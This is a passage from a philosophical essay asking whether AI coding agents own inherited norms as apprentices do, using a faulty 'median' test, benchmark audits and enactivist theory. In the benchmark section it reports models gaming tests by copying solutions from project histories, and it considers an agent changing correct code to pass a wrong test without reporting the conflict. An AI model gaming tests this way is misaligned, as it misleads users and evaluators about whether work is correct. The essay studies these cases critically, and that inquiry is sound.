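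Such a code is a convention, since another assignment of symbols would have worked equally well if both agents had used it. Detecting a mismatch also resembles the error detection that Bickhard requires. But there were only two agents, and each had a reason to keep to the code because a misunderstanding would reduce the reward for both. The five-year-olds with the marble run used normative language to teach newcomers. The two agents had no newcomers to teach, so nothing comparable could occur.

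Enforcement by someone who has nothing to gain is better evidence of a norm than cooperation that benefits both sides. Researchers have found signs of such enforcement in children, but the children's motives are not always clear. *The emergence of human prosociality* describes a game in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Five-year-olds reject some unfair offers even though they lose by it, but they may do so because they are angry at being treated unfairly themselves.

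Heyes cites a clearer case, in which six-year-olds gave up something of their own to punish someone for dividing a reward unequally between two other people. She warns that experiments on adults make such punishment look more common than it is, because experimenters are always watching. In everyday settings where nobody seems to be watching, adults in Western societies rarely give anything up to punish a wrong done to someone else. Part of what looks like concern for a norm may therefore be a wish to impress the experimenter. Similarly, an AI agent that objects to a violation during an evaluation may not object in ordinary use.

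### What an objection from an agent would show

Researchers could fairly easily adapt the puppet experiment to coding agents. Suppose a software project by convention defines the median of an even-length list as the lower of the two middle values. A coding agent has read the project's documentation and written several functions that follow this convention. Another agent then posts a function that returns the mean of the two middle values, and nobody asks the first agent for its opinion. In one condition the function is for this project, and in the other it is for a project that uses the usual convention.

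If the agent objected only when the function was meant for its own project, it would have done roughly what the three-year-olds did when Max said that he was going to dax. The experiment would also avoid a weakness of ordinary code review, in which an agent criticises code because a user has asked it to. As with the children, silence would be hard to interpret, because an agent might have noticed the mistake but learned in training not to interrupt.

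A sceptic could explain the agent's objection as Heyes explains children's protest. The agent learned in training what to expect after a given piece of documentation, so it assigns a low probability to a function that doesn't fit, and it was also rewarded for comments that point out faults. This explanation may be correct, but it shows that the agent lacks a normative attitude only if the same kind of explanation shows that three-year-olds lack one. In that case, people begin enforcing norms before they have normative attitudes.

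On Sellars's account, a trained response can still be a judgment, so the fact that a child learned to protest does not settle whether she thinks the puppet is wrong. What her protest depends on matters more. If she protested at anything unusual, surprise could explain it. Her protest looks more like a judgment if it depends on whether the puppet has joined the game, what the players have agreed and whom the rule covers. Heyes can describe each of these as a learned expectation, but then the disagreement is partly about what to call a complicated set of expectations.

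The same considerations apply to the agent. If it objected to violations only in its own project, that would be some evidence that it had learned the convention as that group's norm. The evidence would be stronger if the agent also applied the convention to its own unreviewed functions and, without being retrained, stopped objecting when the maintainers agreed to change the convention. The AI newcomers in the debate experiment fell well short of this, because they often could not tell the star that one agent liked from the lightning bolt that everyone had to use.

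## What do apprentices and AI agents do when the test is wrong or missing?

In the debate experiment, the researchers had already chosen the norm that the AI newcomers had to discover, so it could not be wrong. Outside such experiments, answer keys and test files contain mistakes, and some kinds of work have no test. These cases bear on the fourth condition that might separate an apprentice from a test-checking agent, that the apprentice can correct the standard she was taught or work without it.

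### A test that contradicts the documentation

Suppose the user in the `median` run had put the wrong expected value in one of her tests. The function is still documented as returning the mean of the two middle values for lists of even length, but the expected value in her test for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 is now 2. The agent writes a correct function, which returns 2.5, and the test fails. The failure message has the same form as in the original run, where the code was wrong.

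The user may have made a slip, or she may have wanted the *low median*, the lower of the two middle values. Programmers use both the ordinary median and the low median. The Python documentation's *statistics* page lists an ordinary median, a low median and a high median as separate functions, and PyMOTW's *statistics*, a tutorial on the same functions, explains that the low median is always one of the values in the data. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the three functions return 2.5, 2 and 3. A clothes shop that stocks only even sizes would probably prefer the low median, because it can't order size 41.

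The agent has at least four ways to respond.

| Response | What the agent does | Standard it seems to apply | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the test | Rewrites the function to return the lower middle value | Whatever the test accepts | It takes the test as better evidence than the documentation of what the user wants |
| Report the conflict | Tells the user that the test and the documentation disagree | The user's materials should fit together | Training rewarded it for pointing out discrepancies |
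| Follow the documentation | Keeps 2.5 and lets the test fail, or corrects the test | The documented definition | It prefers written instructions to tests, whatever they contain |
| Ask which convention is meant | Asks whether the user wants an ordinary or a low median | Whatever the user is trying to compute | It asks questions about most tasks |

A good programmer might satisfy the test, even though that looks like the worst response. In many projects people run the tests every day and rarely read the documentation, so the test may be the better guide to what they rely on. She would then also correct the documentation and tell the user. Following the documentation can be just as mechanical as following the test. If the test were right and the documentation described the median as the largest value in the list, an agent that always preferred the documentation would return that value.

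Reporting and asking both leave the decision to the user, but asking requires more knowledge. To report the conflict, the agent only has to compare the test with the documentation, both of which the user supplied. To ask about the low median, it also has to know that some people would accept 2 as the median of this list, and neither source contains that information.

A researcher could find out which knowledge the agent has by changing the expected value. The median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be 2 or 3 under some conventions, but never 7. An agent that understands medians would therefore ask about a test that expected 2 or 3, and report a test that expected 7 as a mistake. An agent that noticed only the mismatch would respond to all three tests in the same way. The researcher could give a trainee programmer the same files.

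An agent working overnight with nobody to answer its questions could keep the documented behaviour, leave the test failing and explain why in its report, as a sensible trainee would. But an agent that stopped with the test failing because it judged the test wrong would no longer strictly be a test-checking agent.

### Three benchmarks with faulty tests

Developers have met the same problem on a large scale in the benchmarks they use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before someone fixed it. The model's change counts as correct if it passes tests that the model doesn't see. SWE-Bench Pro has similar but longer tasks. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

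All three turned out to contain many errors.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 350 |
| Faulty tasks | 82 of the 138 examined | 200 by one review, 249 by another | 147 |
| Who judged them | At least six engineers per task, with a second team to confirm any fault | A researcher who used reports from AI agents; separately, five engineers per task | Epoch, with a human review after an AI-assisted one |
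| Standard | A solution to the described problem should pass | The same, and an incomplete solution should fail | The mathematics of the problem |
| Part that AI systems played | One model's failures determined which tasks to examine | They flagged suspect tasks and investigated them | They helped to flag errors |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail tasks with faulty tests, which makes those tasks more likely to be audited. Across all 500 tasks, at least 16.4% are faulty. OpenAI summarises the faults as tests that reject correct solutions, but its fuller account also includes faults in the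 problem descriptions.

In one task, the model had to fix a tool that draws diagrams of programs but ignored some information about types. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another task, the description mentioned only one fault in a piece of mathematical software, but the tests checked the repair of three. In both cases the engineers could see the error without a new standard of programming, by comparing the test with the description, just as someone could compare the `median` test with the documentation.

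Experts had already tried to remove such tasks when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, with three engineers reviewing each of 1,699 candidates. The remaining faults became apparent after models had improved enough for their failures to look suspicious. o3 therefore helped correct the standard only in a modest way. It did not object to anything, and it could not have objected to the tests because it never saw them.

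A pass on a faulty test can be suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the software's developers had added such a parameter at about that time, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Like the student who had memorised his tutor's answers, it passed because it recalled what the developers had done, not because the description made this the right solution.

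OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a new audit in which AI agents did much of the work. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied how models had failed. They had to judge whether a programmer could work out an unclear requirement from nearby code or whether nobody could reasonably have inferred it. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and decided which tasks were broken. Engineers also reviewed the same tasks and judged them before looking at the automated analysis.

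The engineers were stricter, especially about tests that check too little, like the two original `median` tests that the averaging function also passes. They chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The agents may have flagged fewer of these tests because a test that accepts bad code, unlike one that rejects good code, leaves no failure to investigate. Even so, the agents recognised many faulty standards that people had written. Like the engineers, they did so because someone had assigned them the job.

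Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark. If 27.4% of its tasks were broken, as the audit's review by agents found, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little account for only about half of this. So models were also passing tasks with over-strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions, either by guessing well or because they had seen the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had gamed the tests by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

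OpenAI was not alone in finding these faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an account by someone who audited the entire set and judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. The auditor raised the issue with the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Getting a faulty standard corrected therefore depends on one's standing with the people who maintain it, as well as on recognising the fault. An agent whose objection to a test goes unread is in much the same position.

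The errors in FrontierMath were closest to a wrong answer at the back of Ana's textbook. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch thought most of the flags were valid. Epoch released a corrected version in June, with 135 problems repaired and 12 removed, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Many correct answers had probably been marked wrong because of errors in the old answer key.

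Epoch doesn't name the AI system or define a fatal error in its notices, so it is hard to judge how much credit the system deserves. But the reviewers didn't have to defer to the people who wrote the problems. If a proof gives 12 and the answer key gives 13, the proof is evidence against the key, whoever finds it. An agent that can recognise this is using arithmetic to correct its designers, although it learned arithmetic from what people wrote.

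### How mathematicians revise a standard

The auditors compared a test with something more authoritative, such as a description or a proof. Mathematicians sometimes have to change the definition or the theorem. The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined how they do this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue between a teacher and pupils. They discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

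The teacher gives a proof that begins by removing one face and stretching the remaining surface flat. A pupil then describes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 is 4.

One pupil replies that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*. Another limits the formula to solids where it seems safe, such as those without dents or holes. The teacher looks for the step in the proof that fails. If you remove one face of the hollow cube, you can't stretch the rest flat, because the inner surface is not connected to the outer one. He then makes this step a condition of the theorem, which now covers only solids whose surface you can stretch flat after removing a face.

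The hollow cube gave the class a reason to revise the theorem, because it revealed an assumption that the proof had relied on all along. Choosing between a median and a low median is different, because either convention will do if people keep to it, and the choice depends on what they need. The cube also differs from a sceptic's invention such as quus, since everyone in the class can see which step of the proof it breaks. The pupils inherited both the formula and the idea of a polyhedron, and they changed them using other things they had inherited, such as ways of counting and arguing.

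However, the classroom is fictional. Lakatos's footnotes trace the pupils' moves to professional mathematicians, who took decades to make them. The dialogue is therefore good evidence that a mathematical standard can change for reasons, but not that pupils normally change one.

William Thurston, a leading geometer, described his own apprenticeship in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He did not really understand what a proof was when he started graduate school at Berkeley, but gradually caught on by going to seminars, reading papers and talking to other students. He found that every field has generally known and accepted theorems and techniques that an author may use without proof, though nobody gave him a list of them. He also thought that the reliability of mathematics comes mainly from people thinking critically about ideas, and much less from checking formal arguments. He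 estimated that a computer program must meet a far higher standard of completeness to run at all than mathematicians require of a proof.

If mathematicians learn the standard for proofs in this way, they may not all learn the same one. Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock tested this in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013). They asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

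The study used only one argument, and the researchers would not have learned much from a proof that everybody accepts. But the result shows that expert mathematicians can lack a shared final test even for elementary work. If a student's professor rejected the argument, another could accept it without either professor being careless.

Mathematicians who met at Harvard in 2026 to grade AI systems' proofs of research problems had to decide how flawed a proof could be and still count as correct. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* explains that they counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and someone could probably repair them easily. Journals use much the same standard when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Some answers were so close to the line that the final scores remained slightly uncertain. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences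 adds that a few solutions were correct and novel, while others were correct but strange or clunky. So the graders were also judging the proofs by standards other than correctness.

### A proof of the wrong theorem

A proof checker such as Lean removes much of this disagreement, and proof checkers have become a common test for AI systems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, with formal statements that a system has to prove or disprove in Lean. But someone still has to write a formal statement that means what the mathematicians intended.

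The `median` example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a programmer wants to prove in Lean that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is the mean of the two middle values, which she writes as (2 + 3)/2. If she declares these as natural numbers (whole numbers from zero upwards), division discards the remainder, so (2 + 3)/2 is 2. Lean will accept a correct proof that the median equals (2 + 3)/2, and the function in the theorem will return 2. With rational numbers, (2 + 3)/2 would be 2.5. The formula looks the same in both cases, and it matches the documentation.

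A more general statement may allow several answers. One textbook definition of a median is a number such that at least half of the items are no larger than it and at least half are no smaller. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, every number from 2 to 3 meets this definition, including the low median (2), the ordinary median (2.5) and the high median (3). A programmer could therefore prove that functions for all three meet the definition and still not know which one the user wanted.

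Lean can't detect either problem. A reader of the theorem has to notice that 2 is a strange result, or that the user needed a single answer. Both people and language models can do this to some extent. A model that checked only whether Lean had accepted its proof would miss both problems, however difficult the proof was.

### Tailors and toolmakers

In crafts, learners often have no formal test. In the 1970s the anthropologist Jean Lave studied apprentice tailors in Monrovia, Liberia, whom she and Etienne Wenger later used as an example in *Situated Learning* (1991). The apprentices learned to make a garment in roughly the reverse order of production, starting with finishing work such as hems, buttons and pressing, then sewing, and finally cutting out the cloth. They also started with simple items such as hats, underwear and children's clothes, and learned to make formal suits last.

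This order has practical advantages. A tailor can unpick a crooked hem, but a bad cut may ruin the cloth. An apprentice who has handled many finished trousers also knows how the pieces fit together before he cuts them, so he can see why they are shaped as they are. Lave found that the apprentices took no examinations and received little direct teaching, yet most became competent tailors.

The apprentice tailors could do without a test because they had many other ways to check a garment. They had finished examples and more experienced tailors around them, and they could see that badly cut cloth hangs badly. If a master told an apprentice that a lopsided pair of trousers was fine, the apprentice could compare it with the pair on the next table. A coding agent that has only one test file can't make such a comparison, but it could make several if it also had access to the rest of the project,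 its earlier versions and its users' complaints. The difference between apprentices and agents therefore depends partly on what developers let the agent see.

But the tailors' apprenticeship is much stronger evidence that people can keep working without a test than that they revise their standards. An apprentice learned what counted as a well-made pair of trousers in Monrovia. He may have changed the cut for a customer with one leg shorter than the other, but good tailoring already included such adjustments.

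In *Toolmaking and the Evolution of Normative Cognition* (2021), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that skilled people internally represent norms of correct performance, and that these norms guide crafts such as toolmaking. He also proposes that the human capacity for norms may first have evolved because it helped people pass on such skills, and that people only later extended it to fairness, ritual and kinship.

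Making a stone tool shows why a craftsman might need norms for each step as well as for the result. A toolmaker cannot put back the flakes she strikes from a stone, so if she waits to see whether the finished axe cuts, she learns of a mistake too late to correct it. She has to recognise that an edge is too steep before she strikes it. A beginner who has not yet learned to make axes may also pass a test of sharpness, because a blow that his teacher thinks was bad can still leave a sharp edge by luck.

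Birch's claim about origins is hard to test because we have early stone tools but no record of what their makers thought. A sceptic could also describe the toolmaker's sense that an edge is wrong as a prediction that the next flake will break badly. This seems to explain much of the skill, but it explains less of the teacher's objection to the lucky blow, since that blow turned out well.

Programming has norms of technique too. A `median` function that sorts the same list five times returns the right answers and passes every test, but an experienced programmer would rewrite it. Many coding agents would probably point this out if someone asked for a review. It would be more interesting if an agent removed the repeated sorting from its own code after the tests had passed, when nobody was going to look.

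### Research without an answer key

AI agents have recently attempted work that nobody could write a test for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two papers that were not yet public. The two papers' authors then graded the results as they would grade a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table have changed so much that a model trained for such tables may no longer be reliable.

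Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the language model, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. The people in charge fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

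A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft the agents wrote, without seeing their other work. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts found later. In the project on tables, the agent tried six ideas, gave them all up within fourteen hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such signal could be found inside the model. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap". The AI reviewer had made nearly the same objection, writing that failure with "six hand-designed statistics does not establish" that there was no advantage.

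So the system as a whole detected its error, as Bickhard's condition requires, and by a standard close to the experts' own. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims until the papers were accurate but uninteresting. Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failure to poor judgment and a lack of creative problem solving, among other things, but note that their co-authors disagree about the cause.

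The agents did not simply seek approval. Kirgis and colleagues found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented results to make its paper more attractive, and the agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. When a new experiment seemed to overturn a negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. An agent that cared only about a favourable review would have had some reason to leave the mistake in. However, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which was in the agents' instructions and easy to check.

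A trial with two papers can't establish much about research in general. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the negative conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, a second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes on one of the questions. It found better data but used up its budget in just over two days.

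The trial doesn't include any human apprentices either. It compares the agents with experienced researchers who spent months on their papers, so it doesn't show how the agents compare with people still learning the trade. A first-year doctoral student given six days to answer one of these questions would probably fail too, and she might also respond to a harsh review by adding caveats.

### Do most apprentices revise standards?

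"Correcting the standard or going on without it" covers several abilities. One is working well when nobody has supplied a test. Another is noticing that a test or an answer key is wrong by a standard one already accepts. A third is changing that standard, as the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue changed the theorem about polyhedra.

Apprentices routinely work without tests, which is how Thurston learned what a proof was. They sometimes find mistakes in answer keys, but very few change a standard. Most people who can calculate a median never propose a different definition, and most tailors make trousers much as their masters did. If people had to change a norm to own it, hardly anyone would own the norms of arithmetic.

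A defender of the charge can reply that an apprentice *could* change the standard, even if she never does. That is more plausible, but we then need a way to recognise an ability that someone never uses. Knowing what the standard is for would be some evidence of it. An assistant in the clothes shop who understands why the shop wants a median size could explain why the low median is better for this purpose, and might suggest it if nobody had invented it, while an assistant who only knows which button to press could not. The defender then has to accept the same evidence from an agent, and today's language models can readily explain when a low median is useful.

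The defender might answer that the agent is only repeating explanations from its training data. That may be true of low medians, since every manual explains them. One could check by asking the agent to propose a convention that is in no manual, for a shop with an unusual need, and to say where the convention would fail. Many apprentices would find this hard too.

With experience, people can gain the right to change a standard, which this evidence leaves out. An apprentice tailor who becomes a master can decide what his own apprentices will learn, and a doctoral student may one day review other people's proofs. They gain this right partly because other people come to trust their judgment. When investigator agents identified broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a researcher still made the final decision. But a master usually has the final say over an apprentice too, so the researcher's role alone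 doesn't show that the agents had no standard of their own for what makes a test fair.

The faulty `median` test is a better way to compare apprentices and agents because it requires only what apprentices can do. A trainee who understands medians should question an expected value of 2, and doing so doesn't require the authority or imagination to redefine anything. If an agent questions it too, even when the instructions don't mention possible errors in the tests, it meets the condition about as well as she does. If it changes correct code to pass the test without mentioning the conflict, it has probably treated the test as the whole standard. Some trainees would do the same.

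## Must something be at stake for a learner before an inherited norm becomes its own?

Suppose a trainee programmer and a coding agent both notice that the user's test for `median` contains a wrong expected value, and both report it. Someone who argues that the agent's standards are borrowed can accept this and still object that only the trainee cares whether the function is right. If she keeps delivering bad code, she may lose her job. The model behind the agent stays the same whatever happens to the function. Having something at stake was the fifth condition that might separate an apprentice from a test-checking agent.

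The idea that a learner must have something at stake gets most of its support from theories that trace norms back to the origin of life. According to these theories, nothing was good or bad for anything until there were systems that had to keep themselves going.

### From a candle flame to an error

Bickhard distinguishes two ways in which things last. An atom lasts because breaking it up takes a lot of energy, and it needs nothing from its surroundings. A candle flame lasts only as long as wax and oxygen keep reaching it. The flame helps to supply both, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax and makes the air circulate, which brings in oxygen and removes waste. Bickhard calls a process like this *self-maintenant*.

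A flame can only burn, so it has no alternative when the wax runs out. A bacterium keeps swimming while it is heading towards more sugar, and tumbles into a new direction when it is heading towards less. Because it can switch between activities as conditions change, it maintains its ability to maintain itself.

On this account, an activity serves a function for a system if it helps keep the system in existence. Swimming towards sugar therefore serves a function for the bacterium. One function can also depend on another. Blood can't carry oxygen around the body unless something pumps it, so in Bickhard's terms circulation *presupposes* a working heart.

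An error occurs when a presupposition is false. Suppose an experimenter replaces the sugar with a substance that triggers the same receptors but has no food value. Swimming towards it presupposes that there is food ahead. Since there isn't, the swimming fails to serve its function. The bacterium's survival depends on the swimming, so nobody has to decide what the swimming is for. But Bickhard also requires the ability to detect one's own error, which the bacterium lacks.

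On Bickhard's account, a system's history doesn't determine whether its norms are its own. He imagines a lion that appears from nowhere and is identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in the zoo. Theories that derive an organ's function from natural selection imply that the new lion's heart has no function, because the lion has no ancestors. Bickhard rejects these theories partly for this reason, since the two hearts do exactly the same work. Likewise, if engineers built a bacterium out of chemicals, its errors would be its own. So a critic who relies on this account can't object that an agent's standards came from its designers, and must object to what the agent is now.

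Many philosophers follow David Hume in denying that norms can be derived from facts alone, and it seems to be merely a fact that sugar keeps bacteria alive. Bickhard replies that the usual argument for Hume's view assumes that a new term can always be replaced with its definition, so that a conclusion drawn from facts will contain only factual terms. But some terms, such as "point" and "line" in David Hilbert's geometry, have no such definition and get their meaning from a whole set of axioms. This reply may defeat one argument against deriving norms from facts, but it doesn't provide such a derivation. Bickhard also denies that persistence is itself a norm, and claims only that some activities are useful relative to it. A forest fire also maintains itself, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to help it.

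### Doing badly without dying

Enactivists describe living things in similar terms, emphasising *precariousness*, the condition of a system that ceases to exist unless its own activity keeps it going. In early versions of their theory, staying alive was an organism's only norm, so anything that did not kill it was equally acceptable. Those versions did not account for hunger, illness and fatigue, which are bad for an organism even when it survives them.

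The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo filled this gap in 2005 with the idea of *adaptivity*. *Enactivism, action and normativity* (Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, 2015) quotes his definition. Roughly, when an adaptive system gets close enough to the limits of what it can survive, it can tell whether it is moving towards them or away from them, and if it is moving towards them, it acts to move away. Suppose a bacterium dies if its energy store falls below 10 units, and it now has 14 and is losing one a minute. It is as alive as it was an hour ago, but it has four minutes left. If it changes direction in response to the decline, it is regulating itself by a finer distinction than the one between life and death.

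On this view, sugar is valuable only to a creature that can live on it. Some enactivists conclude that even a bacterium establishes its own norms and follows them.

### Whose failure is a failed test?

By these standards, the failed test in the `median` run was not the agent's own error. A model's parameters last without upkeep, as an atom does, and would be unchanged after a year on a disconnected disk. Running the model takes a constant supply of electricity, but the company that operates it provides this from outside, much as pumps feed a vat to keep a chemical process going in Bickhard's example. The electricity keeps flowing whether `median` passes or fails. The failure message influences the agent's next draft, but the failure threatens nothing that the agent's own activity sustains, so on this account the draft failed only relative to what the user wanted.

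A defender of the agent could reply that passing tests does help to keep it running, because working code attracts customers and their money pays for the electricity. The enactivist will answer that the agent does not regulate itself with respect to any of this. It doesn't notice that revenue is falling and change course. But developers could probably build an agent that did, one that pays for its own servers out of the fees it earns, watches its bank balance, and looks for more work when the balance is low. Enactivists might still object that it does not produce its own parts, as a cell does. *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, by Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, quotes three enactivists who write that in machines "no intrinsic force or process is lumping the components together".

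If they waived this objection, the agent would have a norm of its own, which would be to keep its balance up. It still wouldn't have a norm for medians. If its customers were happy to pay for functions that returned the upper middle value, writing those functions would satisfy the agent's norm.

### Survival and the sum of 68 and 57

The same problem arises for people. Ana's survival does not make 125 the right answer to 68 + 57, since she could answer 5 and live just as long. If she kept a shop, she could even gain slightly by answering 135 and overcharging a customer by ten.

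Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that a skill's role in keeping someone alive can't explain what counts as performing it correctly. They use Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who continues the series "+2" with 1004 after 1000. He has a settled way of responding to the order, and it does him no harm, so he has made no mistake by the norm of self-maintenance, even though his answer is wrong. An enactivist might reply that self-maintenance was only supposed to explain how anything comes to matter to a creature, not which answers are correct in arithmetic. That seems a sensible concession, but it means that the standard of addition has to come from somewhere else.

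The philosopher John Haugeland doubted that biology could account for even an animal's mistakes about food. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, discusses Haugeland's example of an insect-eating bird that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are safe. The bird avoids yellow butterflies, and one day it rejects a rare one that is harmless. Haugeland held that there are no grounds for saying the bird mistook this butterfly for a poisonous one, since it did exactly what healthy birds of its species do.

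Toribio disagrees. The bird missed a meal, so something did go wrong, although no part of the bird malfunctioned. She thinks biology can explain this sort of error, which she compares to falling downstairs because of an optical illusion, but not an error that someone should have avoided. Her example is Joe, a logician who knows that London is larger than Paris, has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and says that St. Louis is larger than London. Joe is wrong even if nothing he ever does depends on the size of St. Louis, and other people can ask him for his reasons and show him where they fail.

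The agent's first draft of `median` is closer to Joe's mistake than to the bird's. The documentation gave the agent what it needed to avoid the error, and the draft would have been wrong even if nobody had ever used it. It is still disputed whether the agent is answerable for its mistake, as Joe is for his, but having a metabolism would not settle that.

### Can a cell be wrong?

In their 2013 paper on the dead cell, Heras-Escribano and colleagues go further and deny that organisms have norms unless they belong to a community. On their view, a cell has only *dispositions*, tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Its behaviour may fail to keep it alive, but that does not make the behaviour incorrect.

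They illustrate the difference with Manolo, a heavy smoker who is disposed to light every cigarette he sees. His doctor warns him that he is likely to develop a lung disease, and he stops. He still has the disposition, but a norm now inhibits it. They argue that nothing could inhibit a bacterium's dispositions in this way, because nobody can correct a bacterium. But one process in a cell can inhibit another without any norm, as when bacteria will not digest lactose while glucose is available. Manolo differs from these bacteria because he understands a reason to stop, and the inhibition alone does not show this.

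The paper ends with a rough list of what following a norm requires. The list was meant to exclude bacteria, but applying it to the coding agent is also useful.

| Requirement | Bacterium | Ana | `median` agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A community | None | Family, teachers, customers | Users and other programmers, if it counts as belonging with them |
| The possibility of error | Only failure to survive | Wrong sums | Wrong medians |
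| Criteria of correctness | None | Arithmetic | The documentation and, less reliably, the tests |
| Telling "I am following it" from "I think I am" | No | Yes, for instance when she checks by subtracting | In part, since a failed test can show that a draft was wrong |
| Sanctions that teach this difference | None | Her teacher's corrections | Training rewards and failed tests, if those are sanctions |

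So the social account, which doesn't require a learner to have anything at stake, reverses the enactivist ranking. It places the agent above a bacterium because the agent meets several of its requirements at least in part, despite apparently having nothing at stake. A bacterium meets none of them, even though it has everything at stake.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues rule out rules that nobody else could *ever* understand or check, but they do not require a community to supervise every act. Someone can invent a card game, play it alone and then forget it. Ruling out uncheckable rules doesn't obviously exclude the bacterium, because any biologist with a microscope can check whether it is getting closer to the sugar. Their better argument is that a creature must be able to realise that it has gone wrong. They compare a creature that can't to a two-year-old who repeats a swear word without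 knowing that anything is wrong with it. In their view, people acquire this awareness by joining practices in which others show them that what seems correct sometimes isn't, and can then follow rules on their own.

### Norms that were there before the learner

Enactivists have tried to extend their theory to social life. Hanneke De Jaegher and Di Paolo argued that when two people talk or dance, the interaction can take on a kind of autonomy, so that neither person controls it. Heras-Escribano and colleagues classify this proposal, like the others, as an attempt to find norms among the facts that science describes.

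Pierre Steiner and John Stewart, who were sympathetic to enactivism, raised a different difficulty in *From Autonomy to Heteronomy (and Back)* (2009). People who meet usually inherit the norms that apply to them from a society that existed before they did, rather than inventing them. In this respect they are *heteronomous*, meaning that their law comes from outside. Steiner and Stewart saw this as more than a limitation, because inherited norms also make new actions possible. Nobody could castle in chess, or get a divorce, without rules that other people had already made.

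If they are right, the enactivist reason for discounting an agent's borrowed standards also applies to most of what Ana learned at school. The norms of column addition did not come from her metabolism, and she and her teacher did not work them out together.

Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, responds by separating an agent's own normative point of view from the external criteria by which its interactions count as good or bad. Enactivists had tied the two together. The point of view still comes from the agent's being a precarious living thing, but the criteria come from a self-maintaining system in which the interaction takes part, and that system need not be the agent. A shop might be such a system, in which case Ana would bring the point of view and the shop would supply the criteria for giving change.

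This explains how a living thing can be subject to norms unrelated to its own survival. It would also exclude the coding agent, wherever its criteria came from, because the agent lacks a point of view. But locating the criteria in a larger system does not explain why they are the right ones for arithmetic, since a system can last even when its arithmetic is wrong. People published digits of π with William Shanks's errors in them for seventy years, and a shop that overcharges may last longer than an honest one.

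Bickhard sets out his own account of social norms in *Social Ontology as Convention* (2008). When two people meet, each has to work out what situation they are in, which depends partly on how the other person, who has the same problem, understands it. If their understandings fit together, they share a convention, even if it lasts only for that meeting. People grow up among such conventions and become participants whose lives depend on them. This account would suit the choice between an ordinary and a low median very well, since either convention works as long as everyone in the project expects it. It suits sums less well, because two shopkeepers could agree that 68 and 57 make 5 and coordinate smoothly, but they would find the answer was wrong when they counted the apples.

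### Refusing to let a result stand

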